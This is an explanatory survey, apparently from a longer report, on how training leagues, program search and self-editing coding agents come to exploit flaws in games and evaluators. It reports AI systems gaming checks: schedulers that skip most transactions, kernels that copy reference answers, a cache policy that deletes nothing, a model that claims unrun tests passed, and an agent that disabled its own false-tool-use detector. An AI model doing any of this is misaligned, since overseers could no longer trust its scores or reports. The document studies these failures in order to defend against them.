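| Main agent | 3 | 35% current main agents, 50% all stored players, 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3 | Main agents | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
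| League exploiter | 6 | All stored players | After beating every stored player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

Main exploiters play mostly against the current main agents, but one that wins less than 20 percent of those games can practise against the agents' older copies. League exploiters look for strategies that no stored player can beat. A reset returns an exploiter of either type to its starting weights, which come from imitating human games.

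### Weighting opponents by win rate

Most stored players are eventually too weak to teach a main agent anything. The league therefore chooses opponents according to past results. If w(B) is an agent's win rate against stored player B, the chance that B is its next opponent is

f(w(B)) / Σ f(w(C)),

where the sum covers every candidate C. Main agents normally use f(w) = (1 − w)^p, which favours the opponents that beat them most often, and more strongly when p is larger. Main exploiters and struggling main agents use f(w) = w(1 − w), which favours opponents of about their own strength. The table shows how an agent would divide its games among four stored players.

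| Agent's win rate | Equal weights | 1 − w | (1 − w)² | w(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 25% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

The weighting matters most when a dangerous strategy is rare. Suppose an agent beats each of 99 stored players 95 percent of the time and loses to one other player 95 percent of the time. With equal weights, it would meet that player in 1 percent of its games and could ignore it with little effect on its overall win rate. Weights of 1 − w raise that share to 16 percent, and weights of (1 − w)² raise it to 78 percent.

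Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setup with one map and only Protoss players. Agents that played all past versions equally often reached an Elo rating of 1,143, and weighting those versions by win rate raised this to 1,273. Self-play alone reached 1,519, but the agents forgot how to beat some past versions, and their win rate against the hardest one averaged only 46 percent. An even mix of self-play and weighted past opponents reached 1,540 and raised that win rate to 71 percent.

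### How human games limit strange play

An AlphaStar agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and makes thousands of decisions before it learns who won. An agent exploring at random would almost never learn to use an air force well, for example, because building one and using it badly is worse than sticking with ground troops. The agents therefore began by imitating 971,000 recorded games from the top 22 percent of players.

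Human games also influenced the reinforcement learning that followed. Training penalized all agents when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. Main agents sometimes received extra reward for following a strategy drawn at random from a human game, including the order of its first 20 buildings and units.

Staying close to human play made the agents much stronger, as well as more conventional. In the simplified setup, agents that learned without human data reached a rating of 149, below the 418 of StarCraft II's "very easy" built-in player. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning after imitation reached 1,020. Adding the penalty raised the rating to 1,400, and adding the human strategies raised it to 1,540.

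The human data may also have kept AlphaStar's agents from exploiting oddities of their interface. The agents can select any group of units on the map and can target places outside their camera view more accurately than a person can. Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar does not seem to exploit these abilities, and they credit the human data. Their evidence is the opinion of Dario Wünsch, a professional player who helped write the paper. They did not count how often agents used these abilities with and without the penalty for departing from human play.

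*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a reason to expect such an effect. It argues that learning agents are useful for finding exploits because, unlike human testers, they have no built-in assumptions about how people are meant to play. AlphaStar's agents do have some, but the penalty only measures distance from human play, so it discourages a good new strategy as much as the use of a bug, and does little against a bug that human players already use.

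### What the exploiters added

Vinyals and colleagues also used the simplified setup to compare leagues with and without exploiters.

| Agents in the league | Elo rating of main agents | Performance of whole league |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| All three types | 1,824 | 62% |

The last column is high when a league's players can form a mixture that beats other leagues and is hard for them to exploit. Adding the two kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating by 284 Elo points. An agent with that lead would win 67 or 76 percent of its games against the weaker one, depending on which of the paper's two versions of the rating formula one uses.

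This is good evidence that exploiters made the main agents harder to beat, although the test somewhat favoured the full league. The opponents used to calculate the ratings included 20 early league exploiters, and only agents from the full league had trained against opponents of that kind.

The exploiters' own strategies were often narrow. Vinyals and colleagues counted rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each of three players beats the next at least 70 percent of the time. About 3 million cycles included an exploiter, while about 200 consisted only of main agents. The larger number of exploiters in the league explains little of this gap. Each main agent added a copy of itself to the league about twice a day, so roughly 270 of the 900 players were main agents. On that estimate, about one in 40 trios with an exploiter formed a cycle, compared with fewer than one in 10,000 trios of main agents.

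The finished main agents ranked above 99.8 percent of active human players online, but they played under anonymous accounts, so opponents could not study them or practise against them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar would be over repeated games. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who lost 5–0 to an earlier version, could still spot some weaknesses in the new one.

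### New attackers against a varied population

A better test of robustness is to train a new opponent solely to beat the finished agent, the kind of test KataGo failed. Czempin and Gleave ran such tests in two small games for *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). They also describe an earlier experiment in which an attacker was supposed to block its opponent's path but instead learned to fall over and curl into a ball. This would be useless against most players, but it made the victim lose its balance. The attacker had trained for only 3 percent as many steps as the victim.

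Their defence was to train one agent, the protagonist, against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights. Training alternated between improving the opponents against a fixed protagonist and improving the protagonist against all the fixed opponents. Despite the paper's title, weak agents never copied the weights of strong ones, so the experiment tests the effect of varied opponents and not the effect of copying weights.

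The first game was Laser Tag, in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. Czempin and Gleave trained five victims by each method for 25 million steps, then trained three attackers against each victim for up to 50 million. Attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to start beating victims trained by self-play. Other victims trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 or 80 opponents, and larger populations generally delayed the first successful attack for longer, though the results were noisy. Attackers needed almost twice as many steps to beat victims trained against 80 opponents as to beat those trained by self-play.

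The defence with 80 opponents made the attacker's work almost twice as long, but it took about 2 billion training steps, 81 times as many as self-play. This is because every opponent trained for as long as the protagonist.

Attackers that kept training eventually beat the agents trained against populations on average, but their results against the self-play agents got worse after about 20 million steps. In an early version of their paper, Czempin and Gleave concluded that self-play was more robust against attackers that train longer. In the final version, they still report the result but suggest that training an attacker against a self-play agent may be less stable.

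If that is the reason, self-play offers little real protection, because an attacker could save its best version and stop before its performance declines. Some self-play agents were also hard to attack from the start and others were easy, while the agents trained against populations were more consistent.

In the other game, Simple Push, one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and the other has to work it out by watching. At first no attack succeeded. When the researchers let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the score, attackers began to succeed once there were at least 50 possible messages. A perfect player would ignore the messages, but they gave attackers a way to confuse an imperfect one. Training against two opponents made the victim much more robust, and using up to 16 brought no clear further benefit. Czempin and Gleave suggest that this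 is because Simple Push has only a handful of broad strategies, whereas Laser Tag allows more variation.

### An imagined bug in the game engine

A varied set of opponents can thus make it harder to find weaknesses in an agent, but a bug in the game itself remains however well the agents play. Suppose that in StarCraft II, a unit became invulnerable for a few seconds after receiving two particular commands in quick succession. What happens next is inferred from the league's rules.

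A main exploiter might well find the bug before a main agent did. It only has to beat three opponents, so a trick that fails against everyone else would still pay. It also gets many fresh starts. AlphaStar processed about 50,000 steps a second for each agent, so 4 billion steps take about 22 hours. Even if the three main exploiters always used their full time, they would complete 141 runs in 44 days. If each run had a 2 percent chance of finding the bug, the chance that at least one would find it is

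1 − 0.98^141 ≈ 94 percent.

The human data would probably make agents less likely to exploit the bug in any given run, since every run starts from human play and the penalty discourages unusual commands. But agents could still use those commands, and if exploiting the bug won nearly every game, the extra reward could easily outweigh the penalty.

Once the exploiter beats all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, the league stores a copy and resets the exploiter. The main agents then meet the stored copy often, because it beats them. If they can defend themselves, perhaps by retreating until the unit becomes vulnerable again, they have a strong incentive to learn how. The agents would then be protected but the bug would still be in the game, much as with the hiders' defence against box surfing.

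If no defence against the bug exists, the main agents lose whatever they do, and they learn almost nothing from games that all end the same way. If the league weighted opponents by 1 − w, where w is the agent's win rate against that opponent, it would keep scheduling those games. Struggling agents switch to w(1 − w), which gives an opponent they beat 1 percent of the time only about a twenty-fifth of the weight of an evenly matched one. The league would then largely stop training against the bug, even though the main agents could still lose to it.

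The main agents could also start using the bug themselves. They would have to find the two commands on their own, because reinforcement learning strengthens an agent's own successful actions and does not imitate its opponent's. If a main agent did find the commands, training would keep reinforcing them as long as they won games. Because main agents are never reset, the finished system could still use the bug.

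The league preserves the exploit mainly as something for main agents to practise against. When a main agent beats the stored exploiter every time, the exploiter's matchmaking weight falls to zero and the two stop playing. If later training weakens the main agent's defence, it begins to lose to the exploiter, which becomes a frequent opponent again.

### Resetting winners instead of copying them

When an agent wins by using a bug, population-based training copies its weights to weaker agents, so more agents use the bug. The AlphaStar league also rewards a main exploiter for winning this way, but the exploiter loses the behavior at its next reset, and only its frozen copy still uses the bug.

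League exploiters are an intermediate case because they reset at only a quarter of their opportunities. One that found a bug would keep its weights for four periods on average, or about two days at 2 billion steps per period. It would have a 32 percent chance of keeping them through four opportunities to reset.

The earlier version of AlphaStar that DeepMind described in January 2019 worked more like a population that copies winners. New competitors in its league branched off from existing ones, so they would have inherited any exploit their ancestors used. Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019), in *AlphaStar: An Evolutionary Computation Perspective*, interpret that system as population-based training.

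DeepMind also chose the early league's final agents in a riskier way, drawing them from the mixture of competitors that was hardest to exploit. A competitor with an unbeatable bug would have taken over this mixture and played the professionals. In the later version, only main agents played the public, so human opponents would have faced an exploiter's bug only if a main agent had learned it too.

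Branching copies an agent's tricks, but further training can still remove them once opponents learn to punish them. Agents in the early league at first favoured "cheesy" strategies, such as very quick attacks with Photon Cannons, which are normally defensive buildings. These attacks are risky, and the agents abandoned them as training went on and new counter-strategies emerged.

Resetting exploiters is practical only if they recover quickly. *TStarBot-X* infers that AlphaStar's exploiters could become competitive with the main agents within a single training period, even after being reset to a policy learned by imitation. With the smaller amount of hardware used for TStarBot-X, a period with the same number of steps took more than 10 days. The paper introduces another kind of exploiter that continually supplies the main agent with opponents of comparable strength.

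### Looking for real engine exploits

No published account appears to describe a league-trained agent exploiting a bug in a game engine, and Vinyals and colleagues do not mention one. The agents that ran out of the controlled zone in small StarCraft II battles are a similar case, but Dharna and colleagues do not describe them as league-trained.

There are several possible reasons for this. Training on human data may have kept AlphaStar's agents from trying strange commands. StarCraft II is also a commercial game that professionals have played for years, so players had probably already found its most useful bugs, whereas OpenAI built its hide-and-seek arena for the experiment. Such exploits may also have occurred without being noticed. DeepMind released recordings of AlphaStar's online games, but a bug that an exploiter found and the main agents learned to counter would appear only in the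 training games.

AlphaStar once had an unintended advantage that its league could not remove. The January 2019 agents saw all visible units on the map without moving a camera, and they sometimes acted in faster bursts than the professionals they played. Every agent in the league had the same abilities, so training against one another did not push them toward human speed. DeepMind later added a camera and stricter limits on actions.

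In the simplified setup, agents that obeyed the speed limit performed better, reaching a rating of 1,540 compared with 1,392 for agents without a limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that very fast agents may have refined their control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies.

A simulator flaw came to light in another game-playing project, though in a planning program rather than an exploiter agent. *Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes language-model agents that developed a player for Hearthstone Battlegrounds, an online game in which players buy creatures and send them into automatic battles. The planning program tried out moves on copies of the current game, which appeared to raise its share of outright wins by 23.6 percentage points.

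The copies included the state of the random-number generator, so the program could see which creatures the shop would offer next and how battles would end. When the developers gave each copy new random numbers, the advantage disappeared, leaving a difference of −0.65 points with a margin of 1.14. Stronger opponents would not have fixed this leak, because they could not have stopped the program from looking ahead.

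The project also shows that testing against simulated opponents can miss ordinary weaknesses. One version took first place in 24.2 percent of simulated test games, compared with 12.8 percent for its predecessor. Against people online, its rating fell from 8,968 to 7,658 within 32 games. Software failures affected 18 of those games, but the developers also found weaknesses in its early and middle game that the simulated test had missed.

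## Program search with language models: an audit of 600 runs

The developers of the Hearthstone player had language models write and improve a program, while the models stayed the same. Program search automates this kind of work. A language model edits a stored program, an evaluator scores the result, and the system keeps the high-scoring programs for the model to edit again. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems from Google DeepMind, have found new mathematical constructions and better algorithms this way. Because the system saves these programs, researchers can count how many use the same exploit.

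### Copying code instead of weights

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, divide the usual loop into five steps:

1. The system picks one or more parent programs from its database according to their scores.
2. It builds a prompt from the parent's code, a description of the problem and instructions for improving the code.
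3. A language model replies with an edit.
4. An evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The database stores the program with its score, and the loop starts again.

A search repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. Many systems split the database into *islands*, separate populations that occasionally exchange their best programs. The separation keeps one early success from immediately taking over the whole search.

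Like population-based training, program search builds new candidates from high-scoring ones, which pass on whatever produced their scores. Program search passes on exploits more reliably, because the stored parent remains intact even if an edit breaks the new program. In population-based training, a network that copies another's weights keeps training and may lose the exploit. An exploit in a program may also be contained in a single line that later edits don't need to change. Prompts often include other high-scoring programs besides the parent, so the language model can also copy an exploit into a program that did not inherit it.

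Program search is safer in one respect, because a language model can read the code it edits and so could recognise a cheat and remove it. But the repaired program would score lower and be less likely to become a parent of later programs.

### Three search methods and a control

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured how many tokens program search uses and also checked the winning programs for exploits. They compared three methods: OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve; EvoX, which evolves its rule for choosing parents as well as the programs; and AdaEvolve, an adaptive variant of the same evolutionary loop.

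Three of the five tasks come from computer systems: ordering database transactions, broadcasting data cheaply (Cloudcast), and scheduling the work of servers that run language models (PRISM). The other two are geometry problems: packing circles into a square, and spreading points inside a triangle so that no three form a very small triangle (the Heilbronn problem).

Each method ran 40 times on each task. In each of these independent runs, called seeds, GPT-5 mini proposed 200 programs, for a total of 600 runs and 120,000 programs. As a control, the researchers had the model write 8,000 programs per task from the task description alone, so no program built on an earlier one. This independent sampling involves selection only once, when someone picks the best program at the end.

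Search prompts contain old programs, so one proposal used roughly six times as many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) as one independent sample, the control. With exploits removed and token counts equal, search beat sampling by 5 percent or less on 12 of the 15 pairs of method and task. On the other three, all of them Heilbronn, it won by 23 to 28 percent.

### A scheduler that skipped 297 of 300 transactions

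Before the removal of exploits, the largest advantage by far was on transaction scheduling. Transactions that use the same data can get in one another's way, and a good order reduces the total time they take, called the makespan. Programs faced three workloads of 100 transactions each and scored

1,000,000 / (1 + makespan).

AdaEvolve's best program had a makespan of 46, less than a quarter of the best result from any other method. It scheduled one transaction from each workload and ignored the other 99 in each. The evaluator checked that a schedule was a proper ordering of the transactions it contained, but didn't check that it contained all of them. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper on the same benchmark tasks, describes a milder version in OpenEvolve's best program, which dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and completed the other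 two.

| Method | Best score | Transactions scheduled | Score relative to sampling, before audit | After audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 3 of 300 | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | About 255 of 300 | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX | 4,386 | 300 of 300 | 1.04 | 1.04 |

The researchers went through each seed in order and re-ran a program only if it would beat the best valid one so far. This took about six re-runs per seed instead of 200. All 40 of EvoX's winners had scheduled every transaction. In three seeds from the other methods, every program in the upper part of the archive was an exploit, and the researchers dropped those seeds from the comparison.

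A few exploits changed the methods' ranking. Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 seeds used the three-transaction trick, but its average score per seed was 4,766, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both exploits scored 21,277, the other 38 seeds averaged about 3,900, which would have put AdaEvolve last.

Most studies of program search would have missed the flaw because they typically report one run per method, sometimes three. With two exploited seeds in 40, a single run has a 5 percent chance of including one, and three runs have a 15 percent chance. A study that did include one could have reported the exploit as a fivefold improvement.

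### How one discovery became 69 programs

In the worst seed, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates got the score that exploit produces. The model might cheat more often when it edits old programs than when it writes new ones. Alternatively, it might rarely discover an exploit either way, and selection might then multiply one that it finds.

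Independent sampling helps separate the two. Oved and colleagues don't report how many of the samples were exploits. If 21,277 was 5.06 times the best sample's score, that sample scored about 4,205, so apparently none of the 8,000 samples used the three-transaction trick. The best sample also seems to have been valid, because the researchers applied the same audit to both sides and EvoX's ratio stayed at 1.04. Removing an inflated sample would have raised that ratio. Weaker exploits among the lower-scoring samples would not affect these figures.

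A result of no exploits in 8,000 samples and three exploited seeds in 24,000 proposals may look like evidence that editing encourages cheating. It is very weak evidence. Suppose that every attempt, whether an edit or a fresh sample, had the same tiny chance of making the first discovery. All three discoveries would then fall on the search side with probability

(24,000 / 32,000)³ ≈ 42 percent.

The evidence that exploits multiplied by copying is much better. More than a third of the programs in the worst seed used the trick. If each had found it independently, the trick should have been common in other seeds too. But exploits won in only three of 120 seeds, and in those three they were common among the top programs in the archive. Copying explains this pattern easily. Oved and colleagues also conclude that selection spread the exploits, although they do not trace which program descended from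 which.

A third of the candidates is far less than the complete takeover in the idealised calculation for population-based training. The exploit had plenty of time to spread, since AdaEvolve's best results on this task stopped improving after 40 of the 200 steps. But many edits fail, and these methods deliberately choose some weaker parents to preserve variety.

The choice of language model may matter as well. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning schedulers they checked placed every transaction. This could be luck, because if both models were equally prone to the exploit, all three exploits among the 238 winners would come from GPT-5 mini about 13 percent of the time. Search also beat sampling by a wider margin with Gemini, 30 percent on average, so the small margins in the main experiment don't hold for every model.

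### A false price that re-running reproduces

In Cloudcast, a program plans how to send data to several destinations at the lowest cost. The simulator calculated the bill from the network data in the submitted plan instead of the network it had supplied, so the bill for a plan that delivered all the data could still be a fraction of the true cost.

Re-running a program that misreports prices does not reveal the exploit, because the simulator reads the same false prices and produces the same low bill. Checking that all the data arrived does not reveal it either. The researchers caught it by comparing the network in the plan with the real one. Two of the 113 winners they could re-run misreported their prices, including the best program EvoX had found for Cloudcast. Removing that program cut EvoX's advantage over sampling from 8 to 5 percent. Three winners written by Gemini also misreported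 their prices.

Another two of the 113 sent no data, though neither had the top score for its method. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), from the team behind the systems tasks, had already described Cloudcast programs that cut their costs 90 percent by leaving out part of the data.

The most frequent exploit was in PRISM, where 22 of 120 winners answered only about 2 percent of requests. It did the least damage because the evaluator recorded each program's success rate, so the researchers could use the logs to filter these programs out. Without the filter, each of the three methods would have returned one of them as its best program. Circle packing and Heilbronn produced no exploits among 240 winners. Their evaluators check the output directly. The Heilbronn evaluator, for example, rejects any answer with a point outside the triangle. On these five tasks, the number of exploits depended more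 on the quality of the evaluator than on the search method.

### An average that hid the important part

A score can also be exploitable when every program does the whole task. *MadEvolve* (Li, Zang and Münchmeyer, 2026) evolved programs that reconstruct the distribution of matter in the early universe from its much later distribution. The score initially measured how closely each reconstruction matched the truth, averaged over a range of length scales. It weighted every scale equally, although cosmologists care most about the large scales, where ancient sound waves left a measurable pattern.

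The search found programs that lost much of their accuracy at large scales and gained a little at small ones. Suppose a score is averaged over 50 scales, and a program loses 0.2 on ten of them and gains 0.06 on the other 40. Its average rises by 0.008, so it replaces a far more useful program. Li and colleagues added a penalty for falling below a minimum accuracy at large scales, and they say this ended the problem.

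By default the system has five islands, each of which sends a tenth of its best programs to a neighbour every five generations. In several early runs, all the islands converged on nearly identical programs. Li and colleagues describe this as a loss of variety and do not link it to the flawed average. But migration selects programs by their scores, so it would carry an exploit between islands as readily as a real improvement.

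### Five missing characters

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains the clearest record of an exploit displacing legitimate solutions. A language model stores data about every token in a long prompt in a KV cache so that it does not have to compute it again, but the cache takes up a lot of memory. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to search for a good eviction policy, which decides which tokens' data to delete.

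Two of four runs produced policies that were supposed to delete 88 percent of the cache but still scored 95.6 on a test of finding information in long texts. A model with its full cache scored 95.7. The researchers became suspicious, looked at the individual tokens, and found that the policies had deleted nothing.

The original code sorted the tokens so that the k most important came last in a list, then kept only those k. The language model had removed the five characters that shortened the list, so the program returned all of it, and the evaluator didn't check the list's length. With the characters restored, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the researchers' best policy scored 84.6.

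The same thing happened in a later, longer run. At step 1,073 the search had an honest program that scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 that the researchers' best policy scored under the same conditions. At step 1,264 a program without the five characters scored 95.6 and ranked first, and the search did not keep the honest one.

This exploit required only deleting a few characters, a mistake any programmer makes. Ordinarily a bad score would eliminate such a mistake, but here it produced the best score in the population.

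### Kernels that skipped their test

The best-known incident of this kind involved the company Sakana AI. On 20 February 2025, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that evolves CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. The system started from ordinary code for 250 machine learning operations. For 186 of these it found kernels at least as fast as the originals, with a median speedup of 1.52 times. For a few operations, the reported speedup was 50 times or more.

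Outsiders could not reproduce some of these results. Clark's *Import AI 401* (2025) mentions a Twitter user who had examined the kernels. By 24 February, Sakana had said in a statement that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases (quoted by the technology site Hackster in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

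*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a loophole of this type in KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used. The benchmark ran the correct reference program before the new kernel, so a kernel could copy the reference program's results and return them as its own. Copying is very fast and always gives the correct output.

Such a kernel could spread through Sakana's system in two ways. When the system prompted a language model for a new kernel, it included up to five earlier ones that had passed the correctness test, ordered from slowest to fastest, so a fake would have appeared as the best example. The system also retrieved successful kernels from an archive as examples for related operations, which could have carried an exploit from one task to another.

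In September 2025, the company published a more robust benchmark in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It tests each kernel with several kinds of input and several starting states. A revised version of the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times on the tasks without loopholes. Some kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

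### Longer searches and stronger models

If selection multiplies exploits, longer searches should produce more of them. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* supports this. Its agents improved code over many steps using a visible set of tests, while the researchers kept another set hidden. The rate of reward hacking rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100. The study counts any gain on the visible tests without a gain on the hidden ones as reward hacking, so the figures include ordinary overfitting as well as cheating. More steps also give agents more chances to discover an exploit, so the increase cannot be attributed to selection alone.

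*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compared search strategies more directly. Coding agents built large programs, such as databases, with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined them. One strategy always continued from the latest version, and another kept the version with the best visible score. With OpenAI's agent Codex, keeping the best scorer produced the largest gap between visible and hidden results. With another agent, OpenCode, the same strategy did better on the hidden tests than a more elaborate tree search, so selecting on the visible score evidently does not always make results worse.

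Ishibashi and colleagues report that more capable models exploited the evaluator more often, while Zhao and colleagues found larger gaps with weaker models. The two studies probably measured different things. A weak model may write features that pass their own tests but fail in combination, without exploiting anything on purpose. Finding a loophole in an evaluator takes more skill, except when deleting five characters is enough to reach it.

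### Which checks catch which exploits

No single check would have caught all of these cases.

| Exploit | Check that catches it | Check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule omits transactions | Count the transactions | New workloads with the same scoring |
| Plan contains false prices | Compare it with the real network | Re-running the program |
| Eviction policy deletes nothing | Count the tokens it keeps | New questions with the same scoring |
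| Kernel returns the reference answer | Run the kernel before the reference program | Re-running both in the same order |
| Program memorises the visible tests | Held-out tests | Re-running the visible tests |
| Reconstruction neglects large scales | Set a minimum for large scales | New simulations with the same average |

Coverage tests, which check that a program has done the whole job, need few resources and catch several of these exploits. Oved and colleagues point out that they would not have needed to re-run anything if the evaluator had stored one coverage number for each candidate.

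Testing on held-out data catches programs that fit particular examples. In an extreme case from *SpecBench*, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But a program that exploits a flaw in the scoring rule can do so equally well on held-out data, so the scheduler that drops 99 transactions from one workload can drop 99 from the next.

Re-running a program helps when the original evaluator did not save enough output to inspect. It also exposes lucky results. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, recommends running a program twice on the same input to see whether the output changes. It also advises suspicion of programs that finish within microseconds, which have probably stored the answer.

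The guide also recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the language model cannot see. This makes it harder for the model to read the rules and look for a loophole, but a search can still find one by trial and error. For example, the missing five characters required no knowledge of the evaluator.

Limiting what the model may edit prevents other exploits. *Let the Barbarians In* reports more frequent and subtler reward hacking when models could rewrite whole files. In PRISM, a model deleted the variable that set the memory limit, and its program caught the resulting error and continued without a limit. Such restrictions need to be enforced. In their longer run, Poudel and colleagues had marked the code that performed the cut as off limits, but OpenEvolve neither told the model about the marks nor rejected edits to the marked code. Checking that the protected code was unchanged,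 as Google Cloud advises, would have stopped that exploit even if nobody had known about the loophole.

A program that fails a check can be rejected or lose points. *Let the Barbarians In* favours low scores, because a failed program may contain a good idea. The penalty must then be large enough to cancel any advantage the program gained by failing. The three-transaction scheduler omitted 297 transactions and scored 16,891 points more than the best complete scheduler, so any penalty below about 57 points per missing transaction would have left it in first place.

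An audit at the end of a search can disqualify a winning exploit, but by then the search may have used most of its budget on that exploit's descendants, as in the three seeds that Oved and colleagues had to drop. Ishibashi and colleagues instead have a second agent inspect each program right after it is scored, and programs it flags as exploits cannot become parents.

The search can also exploit a reviewer inside the loop, especially if the reviewer is a language model. Dharna and colleagues report that Mikayel Samvelyan's team evolved prompts meant to provoke unsafe answers from a model and used a second model to score the answers. Some prompts caused the scoring model to mark safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled up with prompts that did not work. The team switched to a judge that compared answers with each other instead of scoring them one at a time, and this judge was harder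 to exploit.

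## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Program search edits a program such as a scheduler or a graphics kernel, while the software that does the editing stays the same. Some newer systems also search for better versions of that software. A coding agent is a language model plus ordinary code that supplies its prompts and tools and decides which attempts to keep. An agent can edit this code too, and later versions can be built from one that scores well. A flaw in the score may then do more damage than in a search for schedulers, because later versions can inherit a way of working that exploits scores in general.

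The two best-documented cases had opposite results. In an experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent got a perfect score by disabling the measurement. In AIDE², later agents exploited their scores less often than the agent they descended from. The system had selected these later agents by a grade they could not see while they worked.

### An archive of possible parents

The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, tested each new version on programming tasks instead. The search starts with a simple agent that can run commands and edit files. Every round has five steps:

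1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and its score is the share it solves.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

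The language model inside the agents never changes. If α is an agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is the number of its children that can edit code, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. Among agents without children, one that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of one that solves 20 percent. Once the stronger agent has nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of the weaker agent.

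This would stop one exploiting agent from producing most of the next generation, but it does less to limit its descendants as a group. Suppose the agent scores 50 percent because of an exploit and all nine of its children inherit the exploit. Each child starts with a weight of 0.5, so the agent and its children have a total weight of 4.55, about nine times what the agent had alone.

The archive's main protection is that it keeps every working agent. An honest agent stays available however many exploiting agents score higher, unlike the honest program in the search for cache policies. Keeping weaker agents did not seem to hurt performance either. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20 percent at the start. A version that always edited the highest scorer reached 39.7 percent. One run on SWE-bench cost about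 $22,000, and the comparison appears to rest on a single run of each version.

In the main experiment, the model that proposed improvements could read the benchmark's private tests, so it could have cheated by suggesting that the answers be built into the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes by hand and found no sign of this. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also improved on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages where memorised SWE-bench answers would not have helped. It solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2 percent for the starting agent.

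### A perfect score from a disabled detector

A separate experiment dealt with false claims of tool use. In long conversations, the agents' language model sometimes wrote a command and its supposed result as plain text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed, although none had run. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that these false records stay in the conversation, so the agent later proceeds as if its changes had passed the tests. Sakana AI developed the system with researchers at the University of British Columbia.

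Zhang and colleagues ran the search for 150 rounds with a score meant to reward agents for fixing this. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to 1 point for a log without false tool use and, only if the log was clean, up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2. The points for using tools presumably prevented an agent from scoring well by giving up tools.

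To detect false claims, the agent's code added special markers to the record of every real tool call. The model could see these markers in the conversation, so when it imitated an earlier record, it tended to copy them too. A checking program then searched the model's own text for the markers, which showed that the model had written a tool record itself if they appeared there.

The second-best agent, node 96, scored 1.67. Its ancestors had improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting the record of a tool call from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues consider this an honest, partial fix. Deleting false records addresses the harm that Sakana AI describes, because later steps can no longer rely on tests that never happened.

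Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two changes to the starting agent. The last change removed the markers from the log and stored the tool records in another format. This left no markers for the model to copy or the checking program to find, so the agent would have received full marks for a clean log no matter how many tool calls the model invented. The agents had instructions not to alter the markers. A comment in the new code describes the change as a switch to a structured format, and a reviewer in a hurry could have mistaken it for routine cleanup.

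The published code doesn't show whether the model made the change in order to cheat. Intent doesn't affect selection, because a deliberate exploit and a careless edit with the same score are equally likely to become parents. The five missing characters in the cache search were a similar case.

The checking functions were hidden from the agents while they edited their code. Zhang and colleagues report that exploits of this kind were more frequent when the agents could see the functions, but do not say by how much. Hiding the functions did not prevent node 114's exploit, because the code that wrote the markers was in the file the agent was editing, so the agent could break the measurement without seeing the functions. A log kept by the software that runs the commands, outside the agent's code, would have been much harder to disable.

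### Why the exploit had no descendants

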